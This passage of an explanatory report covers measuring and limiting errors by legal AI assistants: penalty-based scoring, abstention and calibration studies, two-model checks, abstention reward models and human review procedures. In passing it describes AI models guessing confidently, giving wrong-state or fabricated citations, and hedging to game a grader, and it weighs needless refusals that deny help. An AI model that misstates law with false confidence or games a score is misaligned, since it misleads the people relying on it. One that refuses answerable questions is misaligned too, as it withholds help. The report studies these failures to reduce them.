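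Most popular AI tests use this kind of marking, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Developers use those tests to choose which version of a model to release, so they can unintentionally favor models that guess. The paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but it also got slightly fewer questions right.

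### The threshold rule

The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). If an assistant has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns it on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right loses a point on average (0.8 − 1.8), while one with a 95% chance gains half a point (0.95 − 0.45).

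Suppose a test has 100 questions. A bold assistant answers them all and gets 80 right and 20 wrong, so it scores 80 − (9 × 20) = −100. A cautious assistant gets 66 right and 4 wrong and declines 30, so it scores 66 − (9 × 4) = 30. At this threshold, the bold assistant does worse than one that declines every question, which would score 0. The cautious assistant gives up 14 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones.

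| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Bold assistant | Cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 62 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −1,900 | −330 |

At a threshold of zero, the score is the same as accuracy, and the bold assistant scores higher. The cautious assistant scores higher at any threshold above about 0.47. At 0.99, both score lower than an assistant that declines every question, because even the cautious assistant is right on only 94% of the questions it answers.

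Kalai and colleagues also give an equivalent version that is easier to explain. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. At *t* = 0.9, the bold assistant gets 80 points, the cautious one gets 93 and one that always declines gets 90, so the order is the same as before.

### Choosing the threshold

The penalty should reflect how much worse a wrong answer is than an unnecessary abstention. If a lawyer spends 20 minutes on research after an abstention and three hours correcting a wrong answer, the ratio is 9 and the threshold is 0.9. A lawyer who always reads the statute before relying on an answer will catch most errors early, so her ratio may be close to 1 and her threshold close to 0.5. For a filing deadline, the ratio could be in the hundreds, because a missed deadline can end the client's case.

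Demir knows of no measured ratio for legal research and illustrates with ratios of 1, 5 and 10, which correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.83 and 0.91. Demir argues that the firm or lawyer using a tool should choose the ratio, since the vendor doesn't bear the risk. That seems right, and a firm may well want different thresholds for different kinds of work.

High thresholds make scores noisy. An assistant that averages four errors per 100 questions could easily make two or six in a particular test. With 66 right answers, its score at *t* = 0.9 would be 48 with two errors and 12 with six. Testers should therefore report the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers along with the score, so that readers can recalculate it for other thresholds. They should also fix the threshold before seeing the results, because otherwise they may choose one that favors a product they already like.

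### Partial answers, hedges and disclaimers

Replies often answer part of a question and abstain on the rest, so the tester can mark each claim in the answer key separately. Suppose the assistant tells the studio owner, "You owe no federal unemployment tax. I couldn't find California's threshold, so check how the state's Unemployment Insurance Code defines an employer." That reply earns 1 point for the federal claim and 0 for the California one. If it ends instead with "and you probably owe nothing in California", it still earns 1 point for the federal claim but loses 9 for the California one.

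The word "probably" shouldn't reduce the penalty for a wrong answer, because an assistant could then protect its score by hedging every sentence. If a busy reader would act on a statement, the tester can count it as an answer, mark it right or wrong, and record the hedge separately. A reply that mentions both $100 and $1,500 counts as an abstention only if the assistant makes clear that it can't tell which applies.

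Graders can disagree about what counts as declining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open-weight models on trivia and had another model grade the replies. The grader classed 12.7% of replies as abstentions declared in the first sentence and another 7.7% as abstentions not declared there. For three of the four model families, nearly every abstention was of the second kind. A lawyer skimming such a reply could mistake it for an answer, so a legal test should credit an abstention only if it is explicit and comes near the start.

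A blanket disclaimer, such as "This is not legal advice; consult an attorney", isn't an abstention. The assistant attaches it to right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. New York City's chatbot carried such a warning. If the bold assistant puts one on all 100 answers, a lawyer has to check all 100 to find the 20 errors. If it instead flagged only 30 answers, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones, she could find 16 of the errors by checking 30 answers. The tester should mark each reply as if the standard disclaimer weren't there, and compare how often more specific warnings appear on right and wrong answers.

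### Demir's test with the right authority removed

Demir measured abstention with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions. When judges cite a case, they often add a few words in parentheses about what it held. CaseHOLD blanks out those words and offers five holdings, one of them the original. Demir used all 5,314 test items and added a sixth option to each, stating that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 items, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

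In one of these items, the court had declined to create a remedy that looked better only in hindsight. The replacement was about a remedy that someone had pursued too late. All six generative language models chose the replacement.

Two error rates describe the results. The *wrong-pick rate* is the share of questions with no correct option on which the system chose an option anyway. The *false-abstention rate* is the share of answerable questions on which it declined.

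| Model | Type | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision model | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
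| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

A *decision model* is a language model that takes a passage and a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026, after training it to make its probabilities match actual outcomes. Jev had the lowest wrong-pick rate in the table, but it declined about a quarter of the items that had a correct holding.

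Neither rate means much without the other. Demir also tested Qwen3-8B, a small model that a firm could run on its own computer. Before any extra training, its wrong-pick rate was 21.8%, lower than Jev's, but it declined 58.1% of the answerable items.

The two rates together don't show how often a system chooses a wrong holding when the right one is on the list. Demir's figures imply that Jev did this on about 13% of the answerable items and Gemini on about 10%. Over the whole test, they chose wrong holdings about equally often, Jev on 18% of items and Gemini on 19%. This comparison depends on how many items lack a correct option, which was 31% here. If only 5% did, Gemini would choose wrongly on about 11% of all items and Jev on about 14%, and Gemini would also decline far less often.

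The generative models Demir tested were small and cheap, ran at their lowest reasoning setting above "none", and could answer only with an option's letter. A law firm's assistant probably runs on a larger model with more time to reason, which may make it more careful. But Demir cites earlier research in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

Demir also points out that authority can be missing for reasons this test didn't cover, such as when the available authority comes from the wrong jurisdiction. A tester can adapt the method to local rules by asking what quarterly payroll makes a business an employer for California unemployment tax. The choices would be $225, $300, $1,000 and $1,500, which are the thresholds in Nevada, New York, Oregon and federal law, plus "none of these". An assistant that picks $1,500 has probably substituted the rule most states use.

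### Calibration

An assistant can follow a threshold of 0.9 only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a system says it is and how often it is right. To measure it, a tester asks for a confidence figure with each answer, groups the answers by that figure, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. If the assistant gives 50 answers at about 90% confidence and 35 of them are right, the gap is about 20 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

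In a pilot on 1,000 of the CaseHOLD items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. When no holding was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, and its confidence in those wrong choices averaged 91%. Its expected calibration error was 29 points, compared with 7 and 8 for two decision models on the same items. Rejecting every answer below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong choices, but Demir needed items with known answers to find that cutoff.

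A firm also has reason to measure calibration separately for each state, because overconfidence in one state can offset underconfidence in another. Suppose an assistant reports 90% confidence on 100 Texas questions and 100 California questions, and gets 98 right for Texas and 82 for California. Its average confidence matches its average accuracy, but a California lawyer who trusts the 90% will meet nearly twice as many errors as she expects.

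Moon found a similar problem with trivia. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and accepted the answer only if that probability was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this worked better than letting the models decide when to abstain, as long as the questions used to set up the conversion came from the same sources as the test questions. When Moon set up the conversion on one trivia collection and applied it to another, whose subjects ranged from popular to obscure, the result at a threshold of 0.75 was worse than declining every question. A cutoff that a firm sets with Texas questions could likewise let through too many wrong answers about Wyoming.

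### Requiring two models to agree

A decision model costs so little to run that it can check every answer from a generative model. Demir tested this by accepting Gemini's choice only when pplx-decider made the same one, which added about 1% to the cost. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. The share of items sent to a person for review even though the correct holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%, while the share handled correctly fell only slightly, from 78.5% to 78.0%. For every 100 citations, a lawyer would do about ten more lookups and avoid nine errors, which is worthwhile at almost any threshold.

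The pair still isn't good enough to use unchecked. If recognizing that no holding fits counts as a right answer, then at *t* = 0.9 Gemini alone would score −87 per 100 items and the pair would score about −7. Checking whether the models agree also won't reveal an error they share, such as giving the federal employer test for California.

### When the model has only part of the law

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used South Korean fire-safety statutes to test abstention. In this area of law, a general act often leaves the details to a decree or a technical standard. For example, a floor counts as windowless if its openings cover no more than a thirtieth of the floor area, but a decree under a different act defines how to measure the floor area. A model that has only the first text can't tell how to do the calculation.

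The researchers wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that require two linked texts to answer. They asked each question with no text, with both texts, and with only the first text. With only the first text, the correct choice was an extra option for questions that can't be answered from the information given.

| Model | No text: correct answer | Both texts: correct answer | One text: correctly declined |
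|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 51.3% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 43.0% |

When the models have both texts, their scores are within seven points of each other, but the gap grows to 29 points when one text is missing. HyperClovaX was almost as accurate as GPT-4o when it had all the law, but it chose an answer on 57% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. A firm that tests an assistant only with complete documents would see almost no difference between these two models.

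As in the withheld-text version of the studio question, some of the answers counted as failures may have been correct statements of law from memory, since the models got more than half the questions right with no text at all. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it generated the questions. All five models are well behind today's best, so the study's lasting value is its design. A tester can copy it by removing one of two statutes needed to answer a question.

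### Abstaining from the citation

An assistant can also answer a question but decline to cite a specific article. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, tested this on 118 civil-law questions from Taiwan's bar exam. Liao prompted four models for reasoning but not for citations, yet they named specific articles in 71% to 96% of their answers. Most of these citations did not identify the governing article. Even among correct answers, three of the models failed to cite it about nine times in ten, and Qwen failed 45% of the time. The marking was strict, so some citations counted as misses may have been to other relevant articles.

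Liao then added one sentence allowing the models to reason without an article number when they were unsure of it. The share of answers with an article number fell to about 5% for Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o mini, while accuracy changed by less than one point. Qwen, which was much better at finding the right article, still cited an article number in 57% of its answers.

One sentence in a firm's standing instructions might therefore remove many bad citations, but 85.7% of the three models' answers still appealed to law in vague terms, such as "under the Civil Code". A lawyer can catch a wrong article number by looking it up, but a vague appeal gives her no specific provision to check. If the answer key requires a source, a tester should mark a vague appeal as failing to provide one. The assistant should get credit for abstaining only if it makes clear that it couldn't identify the section.

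Asking a model whether it is sure of a statute cannot replace this test. When Liao asked GPT-4o mini to recite the civil-law provisions, its replies expressed uncertainty about every one, but it had still cited article numbers in 90% of its ordinary answers.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A firm could try to solve the problem by writing the threshold rule into the assistant's instructions. Moon tested this approach on 12 versions of four small open-weight models. With the rule stated at *t* = 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%.

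Changing the threshold made almost no difference. With the extra line in place, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points, when it should have raised it. The rate had little room to rise from 93%, but the rates of four other models, which started between 38% and 66%, rose by at most 3.4 points. Without the line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Other wording had larger effects. The abstention rate was 55% when the prompt gave permission to say "I don't know" but no threshold, and 9% when it gave the rule and asked for short replies. A high abstention rate may therefore reflect the wording of the instructions rather than what the model knows. A tester can check for this by running the same questions at two thresholds and counting how many decisions change.

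Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters. The closest evidence for leading models comes from Kalai and colleagues, who gave the SimpleQA questions to four of the strongest models of late 2025. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if it finds that the answers conflict. The results below are derived from the published scores for prompts that didn't mention a scoring rule.

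| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but it declined about a third of the questions. At a threshold of 0.5, it would score 7 points per 100 questions, ahead of GPT-5 with 5 and Grok 4 with 2. The safeguard cut wrong answers by a third to two-thirds but also removed some right ones. A firm could apply the same safeguard to questions about local rules, although a model that has learned the majority rule may give that rule both times.

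When the prompt did state the rule, all four models declined more often as the threshold rose, unlike Moon's small models. But they still didn't decline often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so each model would have done better by declining everything.

Newer models may well have improved, and these questions were about general facts, not law. No public test seems to report both wrong-pick and false-abstention rates for this autumn's strongest models on legal questions. A firm that wants those figures will have to measure them on its own questions.

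### Training a model to abstain

Developers often refine a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. If the reward model scores a confident guess above an honest refusal, the assistant will learn to guess. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tried to train reward models that score answers better. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and attached sets of ten passages. Half of the sets included the passage that supports the answer. Four models answered the questions from these passages. When the supporting passage was missing, the researchers counted any abstention as better than any attempt. This and similar comparisons produced 1,220 pairs of better and worse answers.

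Before training, the model Ministral-8B preferred the better answer in 59.3% of test pairs, where chance would give 50%. Training on the legal pairs alone raised this only to 61.9%, because refusals tend to be much shorter than answers and a model can learn to judge length instead of whether the answer is supported. After the researchers rewrote answers to similar lengths and added pairs from a general collection, the figure reached 84.9%.

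The trained model also did better on American eviction law, preferring the right answer 70.4% of the time instead of 54.2%. This is weaker evidence about abstention than it looks, because these were yes-or-no questions. The untrained model preferred "yes" almost every time, and much of the gain came from correcting that bias. The researchers didn't test whether an assistant trained with their reward model would write better answers or decline when it should.

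Other legal training can make models less likely to decline when they should. When Chae and colleagues trained two Qwen models further on legal text, both became more accurate with complete texts and with none, but declined less often when a text was missing. A model "trained on law" is therefore not necessarily more careful than a general one.

### The objection that refusals deny people help

An assistant that declines too readily can also do harm. After a needless refusal, a lawyer can look up the answer, but a tenant with five days to answer an eviction notice may have no lawyer or legal database, so the question may go unanswered. If models are less accurate on small states' law, a well-calibrated assistant will decline questions about Wyoming law more often than questions about California law. Lawyers who keep getting needless refusals may also switch to a tool that always answers.

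The threshold rule already accounts for needless refusals. An assistant that declines everything scores 0, and it misses out on a point for each question it declines but would have got right. The false-abstention rate measures these refusals directly, so a tester should always report it alongside any wrong-pick rate.

A confident wrong answer can also leave someone without help. If the assistant tells the studio owner that she owes nothing, she has no reason to keep looking. If it instead gives her the federal part of the answer, says it couldn't find California's threshold, and refers her to the Employment Development Department, she knows where to get the rest.

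This reply is convincing for lawyers, who usually have another way to find the rule. It is weaker for people who don't, and their threshold may need to be lower. Suppose the studio owner would need three hours to find the California rule herself, and six hours to make corrections after a wrong answer. The ratio of correction time to search time is 2, so the threshold is 0.67. An answer with a 75% chance of being right is then worth giving her if it states the doubt clearly and names the section to check, even though it would fall short of the 0.9 that a law firm might set. The threshold should stay high for the tenant's five-day deadline, because she could lose the apartment if the date is wrong.

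## Supervising the assistant's work on local rules

A high confidence threshold reduces the number of wrong answers that reach a lawyer but doesn't eliminate them, so she has to check any answer about a local rule against the law itself before she relies on it.

### The checking procedure

Suppose an assistant has drafted a letter telling the owner of the California pottery studio that she owes no state unemployment tax. Her lawyer can check the letter, or any other document that depends on local rules, in seven steps.

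1. Confirm the jurisdiction, the court (if there is one) and the date. The lawyer takes these from the client's file and not from the assistant's answer. Here, the helper worked in Sacramento from July to September 2026. This step catches answers for the wrong place or year, including those where the client's home address misled the assistant.
2. Open the controlling text. Following the assistant's link is enough to catch fabricated and misused authority. To catch a wrong-jurisdiction error or a missing authority, the lawyer has to start from California's code and find the definition of "employer" herself.
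3. Read the definitions and exceptions. This catches a correct rule applied to the wrong kind of business or worker, such as a household employee or the owner's daughter.
4. Look for later changes. For a statute, she checks the effective date and any recent amendments. For a case, she uses a citator, a service that lists later decisions overruling or limiting it. This catches out-of-date law.
5. For anything that goes to a court, read the court rules and the judge's standing orders. This catches wrong page limits and deadlines, and missing AI certificates.
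6. If the point decides the case, ask a lawyer admitted in that jurisdiction. She may know of a decision or a local practice that changes how the text applies.
7. Keep a record of the question, the tool and its version, the text the lawyer read, the date and any errors she found. The record lets a colleague retrace the check, and over time it gives the firm error counts for each state.

The second step takes the most discipline, because a plausible answer with a real citation looks finished. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking legal research tools whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. Typically, the tools would answer that the state's courts were split and cite a case that did not support the claim.

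Models can also state outdated law with high confidence, so skipping the fourth step is risky. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian law, including amended rules. Meta AI gave wrong answers with high confidence 31.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI's stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10.

For the fifth step, a national list can help a lawyer find AI requirements, but she still has to read the judge's own page. In late 2025, a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray had 224 entries for requirements to disclose or verify AI use and six for prohibitions.

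### Why confirming citations is not enough

Software that checks whether citations exist does only part of the second step. If the letter to the studio owner cites the federal employer test, the software will mark the citation as correct. It can't detect the error without the information that the question was about California tax.

It also can't find an authority that the assistant left out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a document doesn't show what is missing from it, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the research. He cites a New York judge who sees "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings, meaning that they ignore controlling decisions of the state's own appeals court.

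### How many errors survive a review

Suppose a memo contains 40 statements about local rules, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. Each statement then has a 2% chance of being wrong and missed by the reviewer (0.10 × 0.20). On average, 0.8 errors remain in the memo (40 × 0.02). If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

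To get that chance below 5% through review alone, she would have to catch nearly 99% of the errors. Improving the assistant's behavior is a more realistic way to lower the chance. The table below shows illustrative improvements.

| What changes | Errors left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 55% |
| Scoping: the assistant asks for the state and date, which halves the errors | 0.4 | 33% |
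| Abstention: it declines 8 of the 40 statements, including half of the wrong ones | 0.4 | 33% |
| Citation: it quotes the exact provision, so the reviewer catches 90% of errors | 0.4 | 33% |
| All three | 0.1 | 10% |

The improvements require different amounts of work from the lawyer. Scoping requires her to answer a question, which takes a moment. Abstention leaves her eight rules to look up herself, and the table assumes she gets those right. Exact quotations add no work and make the rest of her review faster.

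A reviewer's misses may be correlated. A Texas lawyer could overlook every statement that wrongly gives the federal threshold, because Texas uses the same threshold. Suppose she catches every error in four memos out of five and none in the fifth. The average is still about 0.8 missed errors per memo, but they are all in about one memo in five, which contains about four, so spot checks would usually find nothing wrong.

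### Experiments on human checking

The 80% catch rate is an assumption. Williams found no body of evidence on how often lawyers catch errors in AI legal work, and nobody seems to have measured how often they notice when that work applies another state's rule.

The closest experiment tested the review of debt collection cases in Los Angeles. Most people sued there over old debts never respond, so the company that bought the debt asks the court for a win by default. Court staff must first check the papers against California's requirements, such as evidence of the last payment and a four-year time limit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, randomly assigned 66 law students to do this review with or without an AI assistant. The assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the evidence for it. After 80 minutes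 of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement (a 6.0% improvement) and 25.9% faster than students working alone. The published detection rates imply that students working alone caught 67 of 89 defects (75%) and students with the assistant caught 75 (84%). The assisted students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they sometimes over-relied on it, accepting wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right.

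These were defects in court files, and the researchers had already built the correct California rules into the assistant, so the students never had to notice that a rule came from the wrong jurisdiction. That is probably harder than spotting a defect in a file, because a wrong rule can still fit the facts.

The same study suggests that a nominal review can miss serious defects. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. The students working alone had more time and a written checklist, and they rejected defective cases more often than the court had.

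How an assistant presents its answer also affects over-reliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on general fact-checking, using questions where the AI was relatively unsure. Some versions of the assistant helped people most when the AI was right but hurt them most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't improve. Showing only the evidence worked better, raising people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). A legal assistant could similarly show the lawyer the threshold in section 675 before giving a "yes" or "no".

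LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* describes a University of Wollongong study of "verification drift", in which polished answers gradually make people less cautious. Bad experiences may have the opposite effect. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, while those who had come across none rated theirs at 2.8. These ratings are self-reported, and careful students may simply find more fabrications.

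A firm could provide that experience safely by planting errors in practice memos, including rules from the wrong state. This would also measure its reviewers' catch rate, though a small test gives only a rough figure. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

Late AI edits are another risk. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports on a randomized study of about 100 law students, who all used AI in the last stage to revise a memo. Weaker memos often improved, but some stronger ones got worse. The students had 20 minutes for the revision, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study. A lawyer who has verified the local rules in a memo should check them again after any AI rewrite.

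### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, doubts that AI saves lawyers much time, because they have to spend what it saves on checking its output. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* replies that the argument rests on no new empirical evidence. It adds that a practice can use AI for the parts of a file where it helps, even if legal research isn't one of them.

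The experiments support parts of both positions. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, found that two newer tools clearly improved the quality of the work, and that one of them, which used retrieval, did so without increasing hallucinations. The later trial involved 127 students, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

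*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps the reader looking at the source, and a lawyer checking a local rule has to look at the source too.

The Los Angeles result is especially relevant because the students' time included checking the assistant's recommendations. They saved 24% to 34% of their time on five of the seven requirements, including those that involved searching many pages for a fact. The saving was smaller on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, and could have been due to chance.

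Local rules vary in the same way. Suppose a lawyer needs 25 minutes to research a rule from scratch and ten minutes to check an answer that links to the right section. Checking the memo's 40 statements then takes her 6 hours 40 minutes, compared with 16 hours 40 minutes to research them all herself. She also has to redo the research for the three or so wrong answers she catches, so she saves about 8 hours 40 minutes. But if half the statements are like "no exception applies", she can verify those only by doing the full search, and she saves only about 4 hours 20 minutes. If all of them are like that, she saves no time.

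Williams notes that when checking takes a lot of effort, a lawyer can also decline the work, work without the tool, or use it only for the parts she can verify. In the studio owner's case, the lawyer could have the assistant organize the payroll records and draft the letter, then find the California rule herself.

### Four ways to organize the checking

Having one lawyer check everything is the simplest arrangement, and it suits court papers, where whoever signs is responsible for every authority cited. She knows the client's facts and sees the whole document. But it is slow, and she can miss errors that fit her own assumptions about the law.

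Having a second model screen the document first costs little. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested how well models with search tools find mistakes in legal text, using excerpts from real appeal briefs with planted errors and some model-written case summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 found 63% of the mistakes, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. GPT-5, an older model, found 84%, but only 41% of its flags were correct, so a lawyer would investigate about three false alarms for every two real errors. It caught 95% of altered quotations but only 53% of wrong page numbers.

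If a screen catches 60% of the errors in the 40-statement memo, the chance that at least one gets past the lawyer's review falls from 55% to 27%. That assumes the screening model and the lawyer miss different errors, which may not be true, since a second model may have learned the same majority rule as the first. The benchmark didn't include wrong-jurisdiction errors as a separate type, so its results don't show how well a screen would find them. Demir's two-model check, which halved wrong citations, didn't test for them either.

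Review by local counsel is the best protection against missing unwritten practices and local decisions, provided counsel reads the draft. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in Mississippi, out-of-state lawyers on both sides filed AI-generated citations to cases that didn't exist. One local lawyer had signed without checking the citations, and the other had let his co-counsel sign for him without reading the papers. In June 2026 the judge fined each local lawyer $1,000 and removed all four lawyers from the case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026). Both clients had to find new lawyers. In Oregon, a judge ordered local counsel to pay $14,205.66 for failing to meaningfully supervise an out-of-state lawyer, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction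 Counsel* (2026). The Delaware judge, by contrast, spared local counsel.

Local counsel is expensive, so the lead lawyer should send her a short list of the most important statements about local rules several days before the deadline. Local counsel can give five specific questions more attention than a 30-page brief.

A firm can also limit the tool to jurisdictions where the firm has tested it, which reduces errors before review begins. If testing shows that 2% of the tool's statements about those states are wrong, the 40-statement memo has a 15% chance of still containing an error after review. But the firm then gets no help with unfamiliar states, where its lawyers may want it most.

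*Withers* shows why a written limit may not be enough. The city's lead lawyer practiced mainly in Texas, Louisiana and Florida, and her firm's research tool covered the places where the firm usually worked. The judge found that the lawyer knew the tool wasn't designed for Mississippi law and used it anyway. The lawyer had also ignored her firm's policy of verifying the output. She argued that her filings had stated the law correctly despite the fake cases, but the judge gave her no credit for that, fined her $3,500 and barred her from the court's cases for two years. A firm could enforce its limit by having the software read the state from the client's file and block or flag questions about places where it hasn't been tested.

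These arrangements work well together. For an important filing, a firm could use a tested tool, screen the draft with a second model, have the responsible lawyer check every authority, and send the decisive points to local counsel.

### When the user has no lawyer

*Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) reports that nearly one in four American adults in a 2026 survey had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. Davies, a lawyer, gives the example of someone facing a charge in Kansas whose chatbot offers a promising Tennessee ruling. Davies has to read the decision, find out whether Kansas has the same rule and compare the facts of the two cases before he can say whether the ruling helps. A person without a lawyer may not realize that these checks are necessary.

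She may also describe her problem in a way that misleads the assistant. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that people without lawyers often rely on lay terms or popular misconceptions, and that a model may build its answer on a mistaken premise. A tenant who asks how to use her "30-day grace period" might get instructions even though her state doesn't provide one.

She can confirm the place and date herself, open the statute on an official website and ask the court clerk for the judge's rules. Checking whether a case is still good law is harder, because the free databases of American court decisions don't show that. Canada has a free public database with decisions from all its courts, and one tribunal there considered it easy for anyone to confirm that a case exists.

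A person who files court papers without a lawyer has many of the same obligations as a lawyer. Rule 11 applies to her, and Williams notes that New York's model AI rule does too, where a judge has adopted it. She also has no one to ask when a point decides the case. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, for 92% of their civil legal problems, so she often can't follow the advice to "consult a lawyer."

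The assistant should therefore ask for her state, and her city or county if that matters, before giving an answer she might act on. It should question legal assumptions in her account, quote the rule in full and link to the official text. When it can't find the rule, it should name an office that can help, such as a legal aid group or the agency in charge. If it finds two possible deadlines, it should tell her to act by the earlier one while she confirms which applies.

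The studio owner, for example, should ask the Employment Development Department her question in writing, since California may excuse reasonable reliance on the department's written advice.

### How much checking each task needs

The professional rules don't specify which checks each task needs. The table below requires a check of every authority in court papers. For other work, the checking depends on the risk. The step numbers refer to the checking procedure above.

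| Task and stakes | What the assistant should do | What the lawyer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Background reading that nobody will act on | Say which jurisdiction and date the answer covers | Nothing yet, but start the checks before relying on any of it |
| Advice on a small, correctable matter, such as the studio's tax | Ask for missing facts and quote the current rule | Steps 1 to 4 for the rule that decides the answer, and step 7 |
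| Survey of many states | Give a source for each state and mark those where it found nothing | Steps 1 to 4 for each state where the client will act, including any marked "nothing found" |
| Court filing | Quote each authority with its page, and say if it found no controlling authority | Steps 1 to 5 for every authority, a separate search for contrary law, and step 7 |
| Filing deadline or another point that could end the case | Give the rule, the starting date and the exceptions, or decline if it can't find the current text | All seven steps, with a second person working out the date independently |
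| Any advice in a state where the firm hasn't tested the tool | Warn that the firm hasn't tested it there, and offer sources to read | Treat the answer as a research lead, research the rule directly and consult a local lawyer if the point is important |
| Question from a member of the public without a lawyer | Ask for the place, quote and link to the official text, and name an office that can confirm it | No lawyer is available, so the user should confirm the rule with that office before acting |
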